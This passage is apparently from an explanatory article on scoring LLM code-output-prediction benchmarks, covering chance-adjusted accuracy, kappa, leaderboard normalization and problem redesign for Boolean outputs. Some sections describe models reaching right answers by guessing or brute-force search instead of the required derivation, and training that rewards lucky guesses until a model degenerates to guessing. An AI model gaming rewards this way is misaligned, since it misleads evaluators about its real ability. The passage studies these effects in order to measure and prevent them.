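The reversion rate on the original programs gives a rough idea of how many matches are accidental. A model given an original program is unlikely to be recalling the output of the mutated version, because Yang and colleagues had only just created that version. If the model gives that output anyway, it probably guessed or made a mistake.

The model with shares s and r makes this exact. On an original program, recall gives the right answer, so only guesses can produce a reversion:

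$$\text{reversion on originals} = \frac{1 - s - r}{K}$$

Subtracting this from the reversion rate on the mutated programs leaves r, whatever K is. The LeetCode results show what difference the subtraction makes:

| Model | Before cutoff: originals | Mutated | Difference | After cutoff: originals | Mutated | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 6.8% | 18.5% | 11.7 | 9.3% | 10.2% | 0.9 |
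| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 10.6% | 29.8% | 19.2 | 12.8% | 16.0% | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.1% | 18.3% | 14.2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.4% | 12.2% | 10.8 | 3.7% | 8.6% | 4.9 |
| o3-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.1% | 0.0% | −0.1 |

DeepSeek-Coder-7B reverted on 10.2% of the mutated programs from after the cutoff, but it also gave the mutated program's output for 9.3% of the originals. The difference of 0.9 points is well within the noise for fewer than 200 problems, so the 10.2% is not good evidence of recall. Before the cutoff, the difference was 11.7 points, which is much harder to explain by chance.

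A difference of about 5 points remained for the stronger of the older models, even on contest problems they couldn't have seen in training. Yang and colleagues suggest that new problems still contain common programming patterns, and the models follow these patterns instead of the edited code.

The control is rough because it assumes that s, r and the amount of guessing are the same for both versions. An edit can make a program stranger and harder to follow even for a model that has memorized nothing, which would add guesses only on the mutated version. The 2023 and 2024 contest problems may also differ in difficulty or in their mix of outputs.

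In principle, the originals could even rescue the Boolean problems. For Booleans, the difference between the two reversion rates is the same as the difference in correctness, so

$$r = \text{correct on originals} - \text{correct on mutated}$$

$$s = \text{correct on originals} + \text{correct on mutated} - 1$$

The model with s = 0.4 and r = 0.2 would get 80% of Boolean originals and 60% of mutated programs right. The one with s = 0.2 and r = 0 would get 60% of both. Psychologists use an equivalent calculation to separate deliberate answers from automatic ones. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation* applies it to how people take another person's point of view, comparing trials where the two kinds of answer agree with trials where they conflict. These correspond to original and mutated programs, respectively.

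Vo and colleagues' optical illusions show that models can average near 50% by recalling answers rather than guessing. For each illusion, they asked the same yes/no question about the classic version and an altered version with the opposite answer. The five models averaged 50.87% over both versions, about what guessing would give. But they scored only 23.74% on the altered versions, so they must have scored about 78% on the classic ones. The equations then give s = 0.02 and r = 0.54, meaning that the models worked out the answer about 2% of the time and recalled the textbook answer about 54% of the time.

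That estimate of r assumes that the guesses don't lean towards True or False. The model that always answers True, from the earlier example with 70% True originals, scores 70% on the originals and 30% on the mutated programs. The equations correctly give s = 0, but they also give r = 0.4, although none of the model's answers come from memory. Balancing True and False among the originals would remove this error, since the mutated programs would then be balanced too.

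## Adjusting accuracy for chance

The know-or-guess model also works in reverse, turning an accuracy a back into the share s of problems that a model worked out. With any chance level c in place of 1/K, the formula for accuracy becomes a = s + (1 − s)c. Solving for s gives

$$s = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

The chance-adjusted accuracy is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the raw accuracy and c is the chance level. It is 0 for a model at the chance level and 1 for a perfect score. For Booleans with c = 1/2, it simplifies to 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 70% becomes 40% and 95% becomes 90%. If the answers are too varied to guess, c is 0 and the accuracy stays the same.

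### The correction for guessing in exams

Exam markers have used this calculation for about a century. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of 258 sources, date the rule for true/false questions, right answers minus wrong answers, to 1920. They credit the version for any number of options to Holzinger in 1924:

$$\text{score} = R - \frac{W}{K-1}$$

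Here R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and K the number of options per question. Frary (1988) explains the formula in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*. With four options, one blind guess in four succeeds on average, so every three wrong answers suggest one lucky right answer, and the marker takes off a point for it. In one example, a student gets 25 questions right and 12 wrong on a 50-question test with five options, and leaves 13 blank. Under the formula, the 12 wrong answers imply 15 blind guesses, 3 of them lucky, so the student loses 3 points and scores 22.

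If the test-taker answers every question, this score divided by the number of questions equals the chance-adjusted accuracy with c = 1/K. The two differ when there are blanks, because the exam formula gives a blank 0 points while accuracy counts it as wrong. Suppose a language model faces 100 Boolean problems, works out 40, guesses on 40 and runs out of space before answering the other 20. If half its guesses are right, it gets 60 right and 20 wrong. The exam formula gives 60 − 20 = 40, which is the number it worked out. Rescaling its 60% accuracy gives only 20%, because the rescaling also deducts points for lucky guesses on the 20 problems the model didn't answer.

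Frary also points out that when no one leaves a question blank, the formula can't change anyone's rank, since it applies the same linear transformation to every score. This mattered little for students, who nearly always skip some questions under this kind of marking, but language models usually answer everything. The adjustment therefore changes their scores but not their ranking on a benchmark where every problem has the same chance level.

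### Benchmarks that mix lists and Booleans

Adjusting for chance can change the ranking of models when the chance level differs between problems. Suppose a benchmark has 80 list problems, which are nearly impossible to guess, and 20 Booleans. Model A gets 50% of the lists and 70% of the Booleans right, so its raw accuracy is (40 + 14)/100 = 54%. Its adjusted accuracy on the Booleans is 40%, and its overall adjusted accuracy is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 48%. Under the know-or-guess model, Model A worked out 40 lists and 8 Booleans, and guessed another 6 Booleans correctly.

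Model B is slightly worse at lists and much better at Booleans:

| Model | Lists | Booleans | Raw accuracy | Adjusted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 70% | 54% | 48% |
| B | 45% | 85% | 53% | 50% |

A is ahead on raw accuracy, but B is ahead after the adjustment because it did better on Booleans. A right Boolean still scores 1 point, but a wrong one now scores −1 instead of 0. Each extra Boolean that a model gets right is therefore worth 2 points, compared with 1 for an extra list. If the know-or-guess model holds, this extra weight is appropriate, because guessing had halved the gap between the two models on the Booleans.

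Researchers could instead adjust the total. Coin flips on the Booleans would earn 10% on the whole benchmark, so A's adjusted total is (54 − 10)/90 = 48.9% and B's is (53 − 10)/90 = 47.8%. A is ahead again, and it has to be, because every model's total goes through the same linear transformation. Writing $s_j$ for the adjusted score on problem $j$ and $c_j$ for its chance level, the adjusted total is

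$$\frac{\bar{a}-\bar{c}}{1-\bar{c}} = \frac{\sum_j (1-c_j)\,s_j}{\sum_j (1-c_j)}$$

where the bars are averages over all the problems. This is a weighted average in which a Boolean counts half as much as a list. The two methods agree if a model's adjusted accuracy is the same on both kinds of problem. When it isn't, only the problem-by-problem version estimates the share of problems that the model worked out.

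### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The best-known ranking to rescale its scores was the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face ran for models that anyone can download. The second version, from June 2024, averaged six benchmarks after setting chance on each to 0 and a perfect score to 100. Hugging Face's announcement, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, notes that this effectively changes each benchmark's weight. Rescaling also changed which benchmarks looked hardest. By raw averages, the two hardest were a set of competition maths problems and MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question. After rescaling, they were the maths problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because most models had barely beaten chance on GPQA.

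The announcement uses two imaginary models to show how a ranking can change. The first scores 0 on a test with open answers and 52 on a test with two options, and the second scores 10 and 40. The first has the higher raw average, 26 against 25. After rescaling, its 52 becomes 4 and its average is 2. The second model's 40 becomes −20, which would give it an average of −5 and leave it in second place. When Ilyasch2 asked in *Raw results to normalized results* how to reproduce the scores, Hugging Face replied that any score below chance became 0. With that rule, the second model averages 5 and ranks first.

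Setting negative adjusted scores to 0 restores some of the credit for lucky guesses that the adjustment is meant to remove. On 100 two-option questions, guessing by coin flip gives an adjusted score that averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If every negative score becomes 0, the average rises to about 4 points.

The leaderboard also used some wrong chance levels. It rescaled MMLU-Pro with a chance level of 1/10, although about 17% of the questions have only three to nine options, as ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*. Depending on the exact numbers of options, a uniform guesser would score between 10.2% and 14.0%, which the leaderboard would show as 0.2 to 4.4. Hugging Face agreed that this was imprecise, and ekurtic suggested rescaling each question by its own number of options. In *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, recojt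 raised a similar question about puzzles with two to five options, which the leaderboard treated as all having five. Random guessing on the two-option puzzles would score (50 − 20)/80 = 37.5% after rescaling, when it should score 0.

A post by burtenshaw on Hugging Face's site announced the leaderboard's retirement in March 2025, and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists it as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models. Other rescaled averages are still in use, including CORE, which combines 22 tests of language models. *CORE metric* describes a score of 0 as random guessing and 1 as perfect. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, scores 0.257. In a January 2026 note quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used that score as the target for a model that cost about $73 to train.

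### Chance levels in three studies from 2026

*MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, June 2026) adjusts for chance question by question. The benchmark shows models clips of films, artworks, stage performances and games, and asks what the creators intended. Questions with a single right answer have between four and eight options, and c is 1/K for a question with K options. A wrong answer therefore loses 1/3 of a point with four options and 1/7 with eight, the same rule Frary gives for exams with varying numbers of options. Random answers scored 0.02%, close to the expected zero. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 68.6% when it could hear the clips.

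Also in June, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, adjusted accuracy separately for each type of test. They asked a model to produce something with a given property, such as an example of a concept, and then asked it whether its output had that property. Ten of their twelve tests end in a two-way judgment, so they set c to 1/2. The remaining two end in a multiple-choice question, so c is 1/4 for one and 1/5 for the other.

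The third study, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, from October, shows how much the adjustment can alter a comparison. It concerns quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Izawa and colleagues trained models to recognize whether a 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit version had written a text, using three question formats, and averaged the adjusted scores. After training, the accuracies were approximately these:

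| Format | Chance level | Accuracy | Adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the version that wrote one text | 1/3 | 38% | 7% |
| Pick the requested version from two texts | 1/2 | 61% | 22% |
| Pick the requested version from three texts | 1/3 | 60% | 40% |

The models' raw accuracy is almost the same with two texts as with three. Their adjusted accuracy, measured as a fraction of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy, is nearly twice as high with three texts as with two.

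### Models that don't guess uniformly

All three studies define c by assuming uniform guessing, but models are biased towards some options. Fan and colleagues found that, on questions with at least five options, 28 models chose option A 30.9% of the time, although it was correct only 15.9% of the time.

Despite that bias, c remains correct. Fan and colleagues shuffled the options, so option A is right about as often as any other, and even a model that always picks A would score about 1/K.

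Nobody can shuffle the answers to Boolean problems in this way, because the program determines whether the answer is True. If True is correct for 70% of the problems, different guessers have different chance levels, and the adjusted score depends on which one the researcher picks:

| Guesser that defines c | c | Adjusted score at 76% accuracy | Adjusted score at 65% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
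| Uniform | 50% | 52% | 30% |
| Proportional | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Base-rate | 70% | 20% | −17% |

A model with 76% accuracy might have worked out 52% of the answers or only 20%, depending on how it guessed the rest. If it worked out 52 of 100 problems and flipped a coin for the other 48, it would get 52 + 24 = 76 right on average. If it worked out 20 and answered True to the other 80, it would also get 76 right, because True is the correct answer to 56 of those 80.

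Accuracy on each class distinguishes these two models, although overall accuracy does not. The coin flipper gets 76% of the problems in each class right, while the model that defaults to True gets 100% of the True problems and 20% of the False ones right. Youden's J, the sum of the two class accuracies minus 1, gives the correct values of 0.52 and 0.20 without requiring a choice of c.

The choice of guesser matters most when one answer is always right. In one of Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests, the model gives a valid example of a concept and then judges whether it is valid, so the consistent verdict is always Yes. A model that always answered Yes would score 1.00 after the adjustment, however little it understood. The models' average of 0.89 could therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer Yes.

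### Cohen's kappa

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items, takes the chance level from the answers themselves. For a model and an answer key, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

where $p_i$ is how often the model gives answer $i$ and $q_i$ is how often that answer is correct. This is the usual rescaling with c replaced by $p_e$, the score of a guesser that gives each answer as often as the model does. Chen and colleagues used the same $p_e$ as a baseline for their tests of emotion in speech.

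Their results on sarcastic speech show that kappa can separate models with similar accuracy. From the sound alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the emotion correctly 36.9% of the time and Baichuan-Omni-1.5, an open model, 36.0%. Adjusting for a uniform guesser, which would score 10%, gives 30% and 29%. But Baichuan's answers were concentrated on emotions that were often correct, so its $p_e$ is 31.0%, compared with 22.5% for Gemini. Kappa is therefore 0.19 for Gemini and only 0.07 for Baichuan.

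Kappa, like J, is 0 for any guesser that ignores the problem. If True and False are equally common among the correct answers, $p_e$ is one half regardless of how often the model answers True, and kappa, J and the ordinary adjusted accuracy are all equal. With a 70/30 split, the three are no longer all equal. Kappa is 0.48 for the model that worked out 52% of the problems and flipped a coin on the rest, and 0.26 for the model that worked out 20% and answered True on the rest.

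These errors arise because $p_e$ counts all of a model's answers, including the ones it worked out. Kappa recovers the share of answers the model worked out only if its guesses follow the same split as the correct answers, which here means guessing True 70% of the time. A model that has picked up the base rate may guess this way, but there is no general reason to expect it, so J is the safer choice for Booleans with an uneven split.

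### The guessing parameter in item response theory

Item response theory, the statistical framework behind many standardized tests, can estimate a chance level for each problem from the results. In its three-parameter model, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ gets problem $j$ right is

$$P_j(\theta) = c_j + (1-c_j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-d_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

Here $b_j$ is the problem's difficulty, $d_j$ controls how sharply success rises with ability, and the guessing parameter $c_j$ is the success rate of a very weak test-taker. The equation has the same form as the know-or-guess model, but replaces $s$ with a curve that rises with ability. When a model's ability equals the problem's difficulty, the curve is at one half, so the model has a 50% chance of solving a list problem with $c_j = 0$ and a 75% chance of solving a Boolean problem with $c_j = 0.5$.

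Fitting the equation requires a table of which models solved which problems, but no prior assumption about how the models guess. If weak models tend to output True when they can't solve a problem, the fitted guessing parameter should be above 0.5 for problems whose answer is True and below 0.5 for problems whose answer is False.

The three-parameter model assumes that a single number captures each tested model's ability and that, once that number is known, success on one problem doesn't help predict success on another. Models that share training data or a label bias are likely to violate the second assumption. The three-parameter model also assumes that the guessing parameter is the same for every tested model, although one may lean towards True and another towards False.

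The guessing parameter $c_j$ is also hard to estimate, because only models too weak to work out a problem give much information about it, and a comparison of ten strong models may include none. Researchers can then fix $c_j$ at 0.5 for every problem with a Boolean output, but this again assumes that models guess True and False with equal probability.

### Partial knowledge and plain mistakes

The know-or-guess model has long had critics. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* (1952) lists factors that weaken it, including partial knowledge, the ability to rule out options, and habits of picking certain answer positions. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) calls the know-or-guess assumption "usually totally implausible" but defends the scoring formula on a different assumption.

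Frary shows the effect of partial knowledge with a student who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one option on each. The student guesses among the remaining three and on average gets 5 right and 10 wrong, for a score of 5 − 10/3 = 1⅔ instead of 0. For this reason Frary considers "correction for guessing" a misnomer.

On a Boolean problem, ruling out one option settles the answer, so partial knowledge can only make one answer seem more likely than the other. In the earlier `has_duplicates` example, a model that used only the length of the list scored 83% without working out any of the problems in the intended way. Its adjusted accuracy is still 66% with a uniform guesser and about 56% with a base-rate guesser.

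Partial knowledge can also make adjusted scores from different formats hard to compare. Izawa and colleagues found that trained models could often recognize the 4-bit text but confused the 8-bit and 16-bit texts. Suppose a model always recognizes 4-bit text but can't tell 8-bit from 16-bit. If it had to pick the requested version from three texts, it would be right every time the request was for 4-bit and half the time otherwise, for an accuracy of 67% and an adjusted score of 50%. With two texts, the same model would score 83%, or 67% after the adjustment, because two of the three possible pairs include a 4-bit text.

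The adjustment can also subtract too much. Suppose a model traces 100 Boolean programs without guessing, but misreads an operator in 10 of them in a way that flips the answer. It gets 90% right by tracing, but its adjusted accuracy is 80%, because the formula subtracts one correct answer as a lucky guess for each wrong answer.

The adjustment is still useful because it shows where a model's accuracy falls between the chosen chance level and a perfect score, however the model produced its answers. This is enough to keep readers from treating 60% on Booleans as equivalent to 60% on lists. Interpreting the adjusted score as the share of problems worked out requires the know-or-guess model, and on Booleans that share is best treated as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

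### Larger errors and negative scores

Dividing by 1 − c also magnifies the sampling error, so the error doubled for CRUXEval's Booleans. In one of Mancoridis and Hitzig's two-way tests, the models' average agreement was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.02. After the adjustment it was 0.66 with a standard error of 0.04.

On a benchmark made only of Booleans, the adjustment doubles both the standard error and the distance from chance, so 60% on 100 problems is two standard errors above chance before and after. On a mixed benchmark, adjusting problem by problem reduces precision because it gives extra weight to the Booleans. For model A, with its 80 lists and 20 Booleans, the standard error is 4.9 points for raw accuracy, 5.5 for the adjusted total and 6.1 for the problem-by-problem average. The 20 Booleans contribute 17% of the variance in the raw score and 46% in the problem-by-problem average.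 Models A and B were only one or two points apart, so neither ranking would be reliable on 100 problems.

Exam researchers faced a similar problem. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, cites two studies that found right-minus-wrong scores less reliable than counts of right answers. Skipped questions must have played a part, since without them the two scores are equivalent. For tests with two options, the textbook recommends using more questions.

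Some adjusted scores will be negative, which makes no sense as a share of problems. Negative scores are usually noise, since random guessing produces a score below 0 about half the time. In Mancoridis and Hitzig's hardest test, the average over ten models was −0.08 with a standard error of 0.05, which is consistent with random guessing.

A score well below zero can also be informative. When Mistral Large had to produce a non-example of a concept and then judge it, its two answers agreed only 28% of the time, which gives an adjusted score of −0.44 with a standard error of 0.18. Random guessing would rarely score this low on one test, though a few extreme results are likely with ten models and twelve tests. If the result holds up, Mistral Large contradicted its first answer more often than not, and setting every negative score to 0 would have made this look like guessing.

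## Excluding or redesigning Boolean problems

Adjusting a score for chance subtracts an estimate of the lucky guesses. Researchers can also lower the chance level by dropping problems whose answers are easy to guess, or by changing the question so that a guess rarely works.

### Dropping guessable problems from training data

Several clear examples of exclusion come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. For *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) collected maths problems for this purpose and removed all the True/False, Yes/No and multiple-choice questions they could find. They removed these because a model can pick the right option without the right reasoning, which makes the reward a poor guide to what it should learn.

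Albalak and colleagues' filters matched 949 True/False and 5,375 Yes/No questions, about 1% of the 643,374 problems they started with. The loss was uneven, because 86% of the Yes/No questions came from a single collection of olympiad problems. The filters also matched 117,018 multiple-choice questions, and the team recovered 47,010 by having a language model rewrite them to ask for the answer directly, without options.

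That fix doesn't work for Yes/No questions because they have no hidden value to ask for. The open version of "Does such a number exist?" is usually a request for an example or a proof, and *Big-Math* also excludes proofs because they are hard to check quickly.

Other developers have handled multiple-choice questions similarly. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports that the teams behind two 2025 models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, either discarded these questions or made them open-ended. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from Mistral, also describes rewriting multiple-choice questions, partly to make them harder.

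The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a broader filter. It drops yes/no questions, questions that list a few candidate answers, and questions with only a few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix. It also drops questions whose answer is unusually common across the collection, such as 0, 1 or π. In output prediction, a rule like this would remove the version of `has_duplicates` that returns `len(seen)`, as well as many problems where a search function returns −1 or a filtering function returns an empty list. A rule based only on output type would keep all of these.

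A third approach filters problems by how models perform on them, regardless of the form of the question. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) removes any problem that small models get right in at least one of eight tries without reasoning first. Guessing uniformly at random would produce at least one correct answer in eight tries 99.6% of the time for a Boolean problem, 24% for a problem with 30 plausible answers, and under 1% for one with 1,000.

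Label bias could make this filter leave an unbalanced set of Boolean problems. If the small model always answers True, the filter removes every problem whose answer is True, leaving only those whose answer is False. A model trained on what remains could earn full reward by always answering False.

### Why a lucky guess does more harm in training

Researchers can estimate how many points in a benchmark score came from lucky guesses, but training rewards each lucky guess individually, along with whatever reasoning came before it.

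*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) sets out the arithmetic for a common method called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and each attempt gets a reward $R$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{R - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

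The mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, tracing the program correctly in two and guessing in six. If the output is a list, all six guesses are wrong. If it is a Boolean, about three are right:

| Attempt | Advantage, list output | Advantage, Boolean output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traced correctly | 1.73 | 0.77 |
| Lucky guess | None occur | 0.77 |
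| Unlucky guess | −0.58 | −1.29 |

With the Boolean output, the three lucky guesses get the same advantage as the two correct traces. Guessing still has a negative advantage on average (−0.26), so training favours tracing, which fits the paper's claim that rewards for final answers implicitly encourage correct reasoning. But the gap between tracing and guessing is only 1.03, compared with 2.31 for the list. If the model can't trace the program at all, it learns nothing from the list because every attempt earns 0, but about half of its guesses at the Boolean are still rewarded.

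Adjusting for chance doesn't help here. It subtracts a constant from every reward on a problem and rescales the result, and the advantage formula cancels both changes.

An uneven split between True and False answers makes guessing more rewarding. If 70% of the answers are True, a model that always answers True gets an average reward of 0.7, the same as one that solves 40% of the problems and flips a coin for the rest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that guessable questions can teach a model to guess in its chain of thought until it "degenerates to a guess-based policy", and that this hinders training models to reason for longer.

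Some evidence suggests that guessable questions can still be useful. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* found that training can work even with two options if the wrong option is good enough to rule out superficial shortcuts. For a Boolean output, the wrong option is always the other truth value, so it can't be improved. The nearest equivalent is to choose inputs that make the wrong value tempting. For `has_duplicates`, these might be a long list with no repeats, or one whose only repeated values are far apart.

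### Benchmarks with answers that are hard to guess

Some benchmark designers also require test questions to have answers that are hard to guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites FrontierMath, a 2024 set of very difficult maths problems, as a benchmark with "guess-resistant answer spaces". Designers following such a rule would have to remove or redesign any question whose answer is True or False.

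Making answers hard to guess doesn't prevent every shortcut. Ren and colleagues examined 3,528 solutions to competition and research-level science problems, looking for ones that reached the right answer by guessing, searching or trying candidates where the problem called for a derivation. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers came from such solutions. The true rates are probably higher, since the panel of models that judged the solutions missed 39% of the cases that human experts identified.

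One problem was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. Nobody could guess the answer, but the model took the sixth root, got about 200,162, and tested nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names may be easier to find this way than formulas. They offer this only as a possible explanation for the difference in shortcut rates, which were 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, and 42% on the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam, another hard benchmark.

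Output prediction is less vulnerable to this kind of search. The model above could check each candidate by multiplying, but a model that can't run the program usually has to trace it to check a candidate output. Excluding guessable outputs should therefore help more in output prediction than in maths.

### What exclusion leaves untested

Excluding Boolean problems removes most functions that validate an input, compare two objects or check whether a collection contains something, because these usually return a Boolean. They are ordinary code, and mistakes in them matter, since a validity check often decides whether the rest of a program runs. A benchmark without them can't show whether a model handles such checks worse than other code.

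Boolean problems are about three times as common in HumanEval as in CRUXEval, so excluding them removes a larger share of HumanEval. The effect on the score can still be small. Based on approximate counts for Meta's Code World Model, excluding Boolean problems would lower its accuracy from 85.8% to 85.4% on CRUXEval and from about 95.5% to 94.8% on HumanEval.

Excluding Boolean problems also changes the mix of problems, so a small drop in score doesn't show how much of the original score was luck. If the excluded programs are mostly one-line checks, the remaining problems are harder on average, and the score would fall even if the model never guessed. The score could instead rise, even without the lucky guesses, if the excluded programs are mostly long validity checks, because the remaining problems are then easier. Scores from before and after an exclusion are therefore not comparable, and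 neither are scores from two benchmarks that exclude different kinds of problems.

Filtering out common answers would remove many edge cases that programmers often get wrong, such as when a function finds nothing and returns an empty list. A model could also learn that the answer is never an empty list.

### Asking which input gives True

Benchmark designers can keep the Boolean function and change the question. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) did this in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* when they rebuilt BIG-Bench Hard, an older set of 23 reasoning tasks. One of their complaints was that random guessing scored well, because eight of the tasks had only two possible answers and another five had at most five.

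In one of the two-answer tasks, models had to give the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". Kazemi and colleagues first tried making the expressions longer, but their reference model stayed accurate by treating each expression as a line of Python. In the final version, the expressions also include statements in words and mathematics, and the model must pick the true expression from five options, so uniform guessing scores 20% on average instead of 50%.

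The same change would work for `has_duplicates`. The model could get five lists and have to pick the only one that contains a repeat. This also removes label bias, because the model no longer answers True or False. But a model that finds the repeat in the second list can stop there without checking the remaining lists.

### Joint scoring

Joint scoring counts a group of related questions as correct only if every answer in it is correct. For a Boolean function, the group can be the same function on $m$ different inputs. A uniform guesser has to guess right $m$ times in a row, so its expected score is

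$$\frac{1}{2^m}$$

If each Boolean problem asks for the function's output on five inputs and counts as solved only when all five answers are correct, a uniform guesser solves it with probability 1/32, or about 3%. On a benchmark where 20% of the problems are Boolean and the rest can't be guessed, this change would reduce the guesser's expected score from 10% to 0.6%.

Each group of inputs must include both True and False answers. If `has_duplicates` returns True on all five lists, a model that always answers True passes. Picking the lists at random isn't enough, because when 70% of them contain a repeat, all five do about 17% of the time. But the mix shouldn't be fixed either. If every group has exactly three True answers and two False ones, there are only ten possible patterns, and guessing among them succeeds 10% of the time. Allowing any pattern except all True and all False is better,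 because it leaves 30 patterns and a chance level of 3.3%.

The inputs should also look alike. In the earlier example, which used lists of three and seven digits, a model that relied only on length was right 83% of the time. It would get five lists in a row right about 39% of the time, far above the 3% expected from random guessing. Lists of equal length, such as `[4, 7, 4, 1, 7]` and `[4, 7, 2, 1, 9]`, would remove this shortcut.

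Joint scoring also punishes occasional slips. A model that traces each input correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all five right only 77% of the time. This can change which of two models looks better:

| Model | Accuracy on single inputs | All five inputs right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works out 60% of the programs, guesses on the rest | 80% | 61% |
| Traces every program, but slips on 20% of inputs | 80% | 33% |

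The second model follows every program and never guesses, yet its joint score is about half that of the first. A less strict rule is to ask about ten inputs and require at least nine correct answers. The uniform guesser then scores 1.1%, and the model that is right 95% of the time passes on 91% of the programs. Each group of ten must then have at least two True and two False answers, or a model that always gives the same answer could pass with one mistake.

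The extra questions also cost money and may be more useful if they cover more programs. CRUXEval has about 49 Boolean problems. If a model can work out 60% of the programs for any input and guesses on the rest, asking one question per program gives an estimate of that 60% with a standard error of 11.4 points. Joint scoring with five inputs per program reduces the error to about 7.2 points, but asking one question about each of 245 different programs would reduce it to 5.1. Joint scoring is most useful when programs are scarce, or when the aim is to test whether a model understands a particular function.

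### Consistency on neighbouring inputs

In an April 2026 study, Spiess and colleagues applied joint scoring to output prediction, although they were more interested in robustness than in guessing. For each of 684 CRUXEval programs, they created ten new inputs by making small random changes to the original one. They then counted the programs on which a model predicted every output correctly, reasoning that a model that understands a program should get all of them right.

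The last column below is what each model would score if its mistakes fell at random across all the programs and inputs:

| Model | Accuracy on changed inputs | All ten right | All ten right if mistakes were random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% | 94% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.6% | 82.8% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 56.1% | 10% |
| Nemotron 7B | 43.3% | 4.4% | Under 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 41.8% | 16.8% | Under 0.1% |

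GPT-5.2's mistakes were concentrated in certain programs. On the 44% of programs where it made any mistake, it got nearly half the inputs wrong. GPT-5 Nano made a mistake on 17% of programs but got only about two inputs in ten wrong on those, which looks more like occasional slips. These patterns can't be distinguished by accuracy alone. Nemotron 7B and Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B, two small open models, had almost the same accuracy, but Qwen got all ten inputs right on nearly four times as many programs.

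Most of the outputs in this study are not Booleans, so guessing explains little of these results. Applying the same method to Boolean functions would require choosing the inputs more carefully, because small changes often leave a Boolean output unchanged. In the CRUXEval program that looks for "kG" at the end of a text, for example, a random edit will almost never turn False into True, so a model could predict all ten outputs correctly by always answering False. Spiess and colleagues required the ten inputs to differ but did not require the outputs to differ.

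### Asking for the working

Another way to make a guess fail is to ask for an intermediate value along with the Boolean answer. For `has_duplicates`, the question could ask for the final contents of `seen` as well as True or False. The model in the earlier example that missed the second 4 but still answered True would then be marked wrong.

Asking for the first value that repeats would work on lists with a repeat, but on other lists the right answer is "none", which a model can guess. The contents of `seen` are hard to guess in both cases. Running the program produces the correct value, so asking for a value instead of a Boolean takes benchmark designers little extra work. But it asks for more than the original question did, so scores may fall for reasons other than the loss of lucky guesses.

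Training can reward a model's answer and its reasoning separately. *VeriLogic* (2026) does this for logic questions whose answer is True, False or Unknown. A model that correctly answers True but submits a proof that fails the check gets credit for the answer but none for the proof or for consistency between the two. Unknown is harder to handle, because failing to prove or disprove a statement doesn't show that it is undecided. *VeriLogic* doesn't count such a failure as a verified answer.

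### Asking for a proof

A formal proof is the most demanding kind of answer to require. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that final answers are an odd way to test mathematical reasoning, because mathematicians have valued proof over assertion since Euclid. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) requires proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a computer checks every step, and treats an accepted proof as definitive. It can include conjectures that turn out to be false, because a model may prove the negation.

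Requiring a proof would add little when a question is about one input. Lean can determine whether `has_duplicates` returns True on a given list by running the function, so the model could rely on the checker instead of working out the answer. A proof is more useful when the question covers every input, as in program equivalence.

*OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, 2026), a benchmark from November, requires proofs of this kind. Each of its 200 tasks contains two programs for the same sequence of whole numbers. An automated search found one of them, so it looks unlike anything a person would write, and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the other from a description of the sequence. The model under test has to prove in Lean that the two programs agree on every input.

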